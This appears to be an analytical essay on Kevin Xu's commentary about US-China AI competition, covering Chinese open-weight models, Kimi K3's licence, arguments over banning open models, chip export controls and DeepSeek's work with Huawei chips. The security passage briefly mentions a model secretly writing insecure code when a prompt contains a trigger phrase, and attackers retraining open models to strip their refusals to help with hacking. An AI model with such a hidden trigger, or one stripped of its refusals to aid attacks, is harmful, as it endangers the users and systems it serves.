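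Xu added that the tactic suits a company only if it doesn't sell what it gives away. He wrote that publishing Meta's data-centre designs would have backfired if the company had gone into cloud computing. According to Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026), an American industry coalition argued that year that open weights may cut model makers' profits but expand the market for chips and cloud services. That trade-off is acceptable for Nvidia and Alibaba, but much worse for Moonshot, whose main product is the model.

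Meta later showed how quickly such a strategy can change. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that by July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was writing that the company had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta also held back the largest model in its Llama 4 family. Companies that had built on Llama could keep the old versions but could not make Meta publish the next one.

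### Kimi K3's licence

Moonshot published K3's weights in late July 2026 with a new licence condition. A company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must make an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. Anyone may still run K3 for their own use without paying. *Kimi's Tightrope*, an Interconnected article by Xu and Graham Webster, calls the revenue threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. K3 is still an open-weight model, but its licence is no longer permissive like MIT or Apache 2.0.

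Moonshot had good reasons for the change. Training K3 was expensive, the company hopes to list its shares, and other hosts had been keeping the money they made from its earlier models. It also couldn't meet demand on its own. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. The new licence lets Moonshot use other companies' computers and share in what those companies earn.

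The legal risk comes from the contract or, as Xu and Webster put it, "With revenue comes regulability." Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official they cite, doubts that courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. But an agreement between Moonshot and an American cloud company is plainly a transaction, so the Commerce Department could block it under a little-used power over technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries. Sanctions could also outlaw the deal.

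This is one of Xu's more useful posts because he and Webster spotted a practical consequence that both sides of the debate over bans could easily have missed. That consequence soon applied to more than one lab. By September Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Amazon, Microsoft and Google would earn from K3, according to Interconnected's *While I Was Gone*, and Alibaba had put a similar condition on Qwen 3.8, with a threshold of $50 million.

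The House committees described the same development as the start of a "monetization phase" in China's strategy. The licence fits either explanation, since a private company with large bills and a state seeking dependence would both give models away first and charge later. But customers are less dependent than the word "addicted" implies, because a company that dislikes the terms for the next Kimi can keep using K3 or switch to a competitor's model.

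### The case against a ban

A month before K3 appeared, Xu and Nathan Lambert published a joint op-ed in their newsletters after newspapers had turned it down. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* argues that open source supports education, innovation and competition. Students learn to program by reading and changing other people's code. Founders can try an idea without paying for a licence, as Zuckerberg did with the first version of Facebook. Linux kept Microsoft from controlling the computers that run the internet, and open models now compete in the same way with what Xu and Lambert call the "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic.

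The comparison with Linux is only partly sound. Thousands of people improve Linux and send their changes back, so the project would survive the loss of any one company. A model comes from one lab's expensive training run, and users can adapt it but can't produce its successor. The education argument doesn't depend much on Chinese models. The three models Xu named in January as the most open in the world came from Nvidia, the Allen Institute in Seattle and a university in Abu Dhabi. The competition argument is stronger, because cheap Chinese models do give American companies an alternative. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for customer service.

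Xu and Lambert claimed that openness generally makes AI safer, since more people can look for faults. This works for the software that runs a model, which programmers can read, but nobody can read billions of numerical weights and tell whether the model will write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The House committees warned that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences in behavior. The US standards agency, NIST, has also found DeepSeek's models more susceptible to cyber risks than comparable American ones, according to Luong.

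They also pointed out that users can retrain an open model to remove unwanted behaviour, such as censorship. An attacker can use the same technique to remove the model's refusals to help with hacking.

Their best security argument is that a company running a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to China, or to OpenAI. But criminals get the same privacy. OpenAI can watch for abuse and close an account, but no one supervises a copy of an open model on an attacker's own server. Open models could therefore make attacks easier, although people can misuse closed ones too. The labs accused of distilling Claude allegedly got access through fraudulent accounts.

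The hardest objection to answer is that a lab can't recall weights once it has released them. If testers later discover that an open model can do something dangerous, copies will stay in circulation, whereas a lab could change or withdraw a closed model. Xu and Lambert didn't address this, though they conceded that open models "may reach frontier capabilities" and that the security implications were worth monitoring. Four weeks later Moonshot launched K3, which rivalled leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

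However, the same objection undermines a ban on American use. Attackers would keep their copies, and only law-abiding companies would delete theirs. Releases can't be undone, which is a good reason to test powerful models before anyone publishes them, but Washington can't require that of a lab in Beijing. The possibility of hidden faults supports a narrower restriction that keeps Chinese models out of sensitive systems.

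Finally, Xu and Lambert argued that restricting open source because of China would backfire by discouraging American developers and pushing other countries towards Chinese models. Xu had been saying this since October 2023, when he published "Washington is Using China to Destroy Open Source". The House committees answer with the example of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to pay to remove it. A downloaded model is easier to replace than a phone mast, and it doesn't need its maker to keep it working. But the committees are right that timing matters, because a model gets harder to replace once thousands of products depend on it.

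### What Washington has done

The op-ed warned of a ban on open-source AI in general. After K3, officials considered narrower measures against Chinese models, most of which they had already discussed in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) listed four:

- adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist
- a security advisory to discourage American companies from using the labs' technology
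- an executive order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Officials who opposed regulation had stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and K3 revived the idea. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

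Blacklisting might achieve less than its supporters hope. The Entity List mainly controls what Americans may send to a company, and someone who downloads a model sends it very little, although Axios wrote that blacklisting would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The Commerce Department put another Chinese lab, Z.ai, on the list in January 2025, and Z.ai has continued to publish models under the MIT licence. Luong found that by October 2025 they were among the Chinese models that had overtaken Meta's on a popular ranking. Sanctions would go further than blacklisting, especially against labs that now need contracts with American cloud companies.

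Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 the government had neither banned Chinese open models nor blacklisted more labs over distillation. Congress was considering two proposals about the government's own purchases. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Defense Department and name ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover "derivative" models, but that provision would be hard to enforce because a company can retrain a model and rename it. In November the administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). That rule concerns how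 labs train and run their models, and Americans can still download them.

Even the House committees put "Build the American Alternative" first among their recommendations, which is close to what Xu and Lambert had asked for in June. American companies have started to build one. Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model in July, and Reflection AI, a start-up with about $800 million from Nvidia, released its own in October. In late November the committees still found that the United States had no open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

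## US chip controls, and how Xu is cited in the debate on China

Americans are still allowed to download Chinese models, but since 2022 the US government has limited the AI chips that American companies can sell to China. Xu argues against banning open models, but he thinks the chip limits have done much of what Washington wanted.

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Xu said that the controls had "worked reasonably well", although DeepSeek's success had persuaded many commentators that they had failed. He thought DeepSeek and Alibaba would have got much further without the controls. He also cited what he considered the most reliable leak from a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and China's premier, in which Liang reportedly said that the controls hurt and that he needed more chips.

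Xu complained that people confuse the tactic of export controls with the strategy of "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for guarding a short list of technologies very closely. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, raised an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if China developed AGI first, it would put it to military use. Xu responded by distinguishing between uses of AI. War is a conflict by nature, he said, but nobody would care whether a cure for cancer came from a democracy. He was also more worried about terrorists and other rogue actors than about governments.

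This distinction doesn't help much with export licences, because the same chip can be used to search for a cancer drug or plan a cyberattack. The Asia Society later made a similar distinction, calling controls "a tool, not the strategy", but it also set out options officials could use. One was a sliding scale that would keep the most powerful chips out of China and let American companies sell weaker ones.

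### The H20 and the "grand bargain"

Most of the argument in 2025 was about the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. It was slow for training but very good at inference, running a finished model for users. Nvidia shipped more than a million H20s to China in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), a summary of an interview with Tim Fist. Fist thought the restrictions Washington imposed in April 2025 were overdue.

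On 8 June 2025, the day before trade talks in London, Xu's Interconnected article *Contours of a US-China Tech Grand Bargain* described what a wider deal might contain.

| Subject | Who had the advantage | What Xu expected |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, batteries and other supplies | China | Chinese companies license technology to American ones |
| Chipmaking machines | United States | No significant change |
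| AI chips | United States | New sales unlikely |
| Access for consumer products | China | A TikTok deal that other Chinese companies could copy |

Xu expected little on AI chips because he thought neither government wanted the trade. Beijing would get only weakened products, and Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Beijing also cared more about robots and factories than about AGI. The Trump administration took AGI more seriously, so it didn't want to sell. He saw Nvidia, and perhaps the big Chinese technology companies, as the only parties keen on a deal.

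Xu was wrong about Washington, which let Nvidia sell the H20 again that summer. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the US allowed the sales in exchange for materials that American industry needed and China had been withholding. Xu had listed both the chips and the materials as subjects for negotiation, but he judged each separately, even though a grand bargain would involve trading one for another. He was closer on Beijing, which by late August was reportedly considering its own ban on the H20.

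Xu returned to the subject on 29 July in *H20 and the Broken Export Control Debate*, a post for paying subscribers. Its public part is little more than the subtitle, "Guess what, Chinese tech companies hate Huawei too!" The subtitle suggests one reason Alibaba or Tencent might prefer Nvidia, since Huawei competes with them in cloud computing.

*P(Grand Bargain) = 55%*, from 12 August, is also behind the paywall. The public part doesn't define a grand bargain or give a deadline, so outsiders can't really score the forecast, which is close to even odds anyway. At the end of the year Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was still urging the two countries to make such a deal, in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*. Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026 and promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to *Managing Sino-American interdependence* (2026) by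 Qiyuan Xu (not Kevin Xu). Einar Tangen, writing in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, saw a grand bargain emerging (*The Emergence of a 'Grand Bargain'*, 2026). The result looks more like a truce, because the fight over chips went on.

By then Washington had loosened the chip limits further. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. The H20 had been the most powerful chip that Chinese companies could legally buy, and the H200 is about six times as powerful, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). But in June 2026 SemiAnalysis still described Nvidia's chip shipments to China as heavily restricted.

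Xu had predicted in the ChinaTalk interview that looser controls would push DeepSeek to raise money, because it would want to buy Nvidia chips immediately. DeepSeek raised money six months after the H200 announcement, but the reported reasons were employees' stock options and competition from Anthropic, so the fundraising only weakly supports his prediction.

He was more perceptive about enforcement. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended checking where advanced chips end up. Xu welcomed this in *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, because Nvidia denied that there was much smuggling while its critics wouldn't show how they got their numbers. Fist's estimate was 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024. But Xu noticed that the plan left out cloud services. A company could legally install Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia and rent them to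 Chinese customers. Congress was still considering a bill on location checks in April 2026, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The administration didn't restrict remote access until that November, 16 months after Xu's post.

### The "real DeepSeek moment"

On 21 August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, an update to its main model. In a comment below the announcement, it wrote that a number format called UE8M0 FP8 was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, which would be out soon. Shares in Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, rose by 20% in a day, the most the exchange allows, and by another 11% the next day. More than 2,800 Chinese stocks went up, according to Geopolitechs.

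Four days later, Xu published *The Real DeepSeek Moment Just Arrived*, in which he called the January crash, when Nvidia fell 17% in one day, a "headfake", or feint. Investors had been right that Chinese labs were good and that open models could compete with closed ones, but wrong to conclude that Nvidia was finished and that spending on data centres would dry up. Within months of the crash, chip companies were leading the market again.

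Xu thought the comment about number formats mattered more. Chinese chipmakers had been trying to match Nvidia's latest product, which the export controls made almost impossible. Now they could design for DeepSeek's latest model instead. He called this a "software-led" approach and compared it to Linux and Android, which hardware companies build for.

Eight bits can't represent both very large and very small numbers accurately, so chips scale a block of numbers to a convenient size and store them with one shared factor that restores their true size. For example, a chip could store 0.00293 and 0.00171 as 3 and 1.75, and record once that both are 1,024 times smaller. UE8M0 is a format for the shared factor. The name means unsigned, with eight bits for the exponent and none for the mantissa (the digits), so the factor can only be a power of two, such as 1,024. BestHub's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and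 Why It’s Boosting China’s Next‑Gen AI Chips* explains that this saves the chip a full multiplication, because it only has to change the exponent, much as people divide by 1,000 by moving the decimal point.

Xu mentioned that DeepSeek used UE8M0 for the scale factor, but he described it as giving up "quite a lot of precision". That exaggerates the loss, since the individual values keep their own digits and only the scale factor they share has to be a power of two. One Interconnected reader went further, warning that the loss of precision "might kneecap an entire generation of models".

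The Open Compute Project, an industry group that grew out of Meta's published data-centre designs, had already included the format in a 2023 standard. Xu noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips already supported it, while Huawei's Ascend chips didn't yet support FP8.

Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) said that markets "appear to have misunderstood" the remark, but only subscribers can read its reasons. A reader of the Geopolitechs account replied that DeepSeek was only following an industry trend and hadn't meant to hint at any advance in Chinese chipmaking. Analysts at the bank UBS thought the remark was less about displacing American chipmakers than about getting Chinese companies to work to one standard, according to Investing.com's *Will DeepSeek’s latest innovation pose a threat to GPU makers?* (2025).

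These objections apply more to investors than to Xu. He was interested in the coordination between DeepSeek and the chipmakers, which didn't require a new format. Industry insiders quoted in Ben Jiang's *Tech war* also saw this coordination. Xu made a bolder forecast about SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. He had believed it would need years to make enough advanced chips even for the home market, but he now thought its existing processes "may just be enough" to supply China, support large training runs and eventually challenge Nvidia abroad. He admitted that DeepSeek's bet could also "fail spectacularly".

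### How the forecast has held up

Xu was right about the software. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it ran properly from the first day on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, and DeepSeek served some of its own customers from Huawei hardware. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that DeepSeek had designed the model partly with Ascend in mind. The model barely ran on AMD's chips at first. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, was ready on the first day.

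Xu had foreseen this possibility in the ChinaTalk interview, in what is probably his best forecast about chips. He said people wouldn't use Ascend widely even if the hardware were better, because they depended on CUDA. But DeepSeek's engineers had learned to program Nvidia's chips at a level below CUDA, and he thought the same skill could help Huawei improve its software.

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950. It said the chips were already handling large-scale customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the median wait for the first word of a response was 277 milliseconds in a two-hour sample. National Business Daily reported that DeepSeek put its revenue at 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices.

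The speed is less remarkable than it sounds. Requests averaged about 98,400 tokens, but Science and Technology Daily reported that DeepSeek had 97.2% of the input stored from earlier requests, so the chips had to process only about 2,750 new tokens per request. DeepSeek also didn't say what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips. Still, this is a real commercial service, which is much better evidence than a benchmark.

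There is less evidence that Chinese chips can handle training. According to Quartz (2026), Huawei said its processors played a role in training V4, but it is unknown how much of the training they did. Before the release, SemiAnalysis had reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The delivery company Meituan has made a stronger claim, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats this claim as still needing to be checked.

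Xu's forecast about volume looks worst. He expected Chinese chips to satisfy the home market and then spread abroad "sooner than most people think". The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory for its chips as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which implies that Huawei produces about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, which would still leave Huawei at about 1%. The gap between the two countries is smaller, because Nvidia supplies the whole world and Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker. Even so, these estimates make Xu's forecast unlikely to come true for several years.

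### The case for the controls

The best argument for the controls starts from the premise that Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would catch up on models that year, but argued that America's much larger stock of chips mattered more. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model, serve more companies and try more experiments. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

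Xu's writing contains two answers to this. One is that Beijing cares more about putting AI into factories and cars than about reaching AGI, so it may not mind being behind in computing power. But factories and cars need chips too, and Liang had told the premier that he was short of them. The other is that good software makes weaker chips sufficient. This has turned out to be partly true for inference, and it also helps training indirectly. Zhong Xinlong of the CCID Research Institute told Science and Technology Daily that every job DeepSeek moves to Huawei could free a more powerful chip for training.

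A stronger objection is that the controls create customers for Huawei. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues that countries cut off from American technology develop their own, and that American companies can lose those customers for good. V4 is a good example, because a lab with unlimited access to Nvidia chips would have had less reason to spend months on Huawei's software.

However, demand doesn't help Huawei much if it can't make the chips. Xu called the limits on chipmaking machines "one of the most effective policies" for slowing China's chip industry, and they are the main reason SMIC still uses older processes. Limits on chip sales give Huawei a market, but limits on machines stop it from supplying that market. If the machine controls failed, the chip controls might well help Huawei more than the United States.

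### From "race" to "co-opetition"

In November 2025, Xu announced that he would stop calling American and Chinese AI a "race". He wrote in Interconnected's *From Race to Co-opetition* that the word implied a finish line that doesn't exist, and that he had been lazy to use it. Others were coming to the same view, including Babic and Wong (2026) in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*.

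His replacement was "co-opetition", which covers three things. Labs in both countries compete for customers, including in third countries. Researchers cooperate, and 12% of the AI papers in one study had both American and Chinese authors. Companies also "co-opt" each other's work. Chinese start-ups built on Meta's Llama, and American ones now build on Chinese models, sometimes without saying so. One of Xu's examples was Deep Cogito, which advertised its model as the best open one by an American company until people noticed that it was a modified DeepSeek V3.

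The new word describes companies and researchers well, but it doesn't obviously fit governments. With export controls, one country tries to hold another back, which is much closer to a race. Xu didn't entirely give up the older way of thinking. Six weeks later he published *The AI Competition as a Football Game*, a paid post with the public subtitle "At halftime: USA 29 - China 25".

By June 2026 Washington was applying controls to AI models as well as chips. In *The Great American Tech "Crackdown" Is Looking Like China's*, Xu reported that the government had required OpenAI to get its customers approved before releasing a product, and had barred everyone except US citizens from using Anthropic's Fable model. The ban came two days after Amodei published an essay about AI policy. Xu compared Amodei to Jack Ma, whose company Ant had its stock market listing suspended indefinitely after he criticised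 Chinese financial regulation in a 2020 speech.

Companies in both countries had to guess what officials would allow, but China's government went further. By Xu's own account, its crackdown wiped out the education technology business and permanently damaged gaming, and he conceded that things in America were "not that bad yet". Anthropic's listing did go ahead that November and was the largest on record, the Associated Press reported.

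### Who cites Xu

Xu's About page lists 17 news outlets that have "cited or published" his work, with 43 links in total, counting one for each outlet without numbered links. The New York Times has seven, the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal six each, and Bloomberg five. The page's Chinese text has 16 links, with none for Bloomberg, the Financial Times or The Economist. Xu seems not to have updated the Chinese text, which suggests that most of the attention from the financial press came later.

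The phrase "cited or published" covers both other people's citations of Xu and his own articles. The Wired links include an op-ed he wrote, and Noema lists him as an author. He also wrote a column for The Wire China in 2020 about what $1.4 trillion could buy the Chinese chip industry. These pieces show that editors thought his views were worth printing, but not that other people relied on them.

In September 2020, Jonathan Cheng, the Wall Street Journal's China bureau chief, quoted Xu on Twitter as saying that running a fast-growing TikTok smoothly would be a valuable achievement for a cloud company. In June 2026, SAIL Media republished Xu's post on distillation and highlighted his claim that China has no data advantage in frontier AI.

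Xu is also often interviewed. In 2023 he discussed a congressional hearing on TikTok in ChinaTalk's *TikTok Hearing*, whose subtitle came from a remark that founders like Zhang Yiming would have been America's best allies in dealing with China. On the Lawfare podcast, which covers law and national security, he discussed the likely effect of new export controls. Prof G Media's *Coexistence or Confrontation?* announced him as a guest for 15 May 2026, just after the Trump–Xi summit. Xu can explain more in an interview than in a quotation, but the host doesn't necessarily agree with him or check what he says.

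It is harder to tell whether he has influenced policy. His list contains only media outlets, not official documents. He says several national governments subscribe to the newsletter, but officials may read it without acting on it. He also wrote about TikTok and semiconductors for the Asia Society in October 2024, according to Interconnected's archive. The society's later line about tools and strategy might reflect his influence, but the distinction between the two is common.

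Nor does being quoted guarantee Xu a platform for his own arguments, since newspapers turned down his op-ed with Nathan Lambert.
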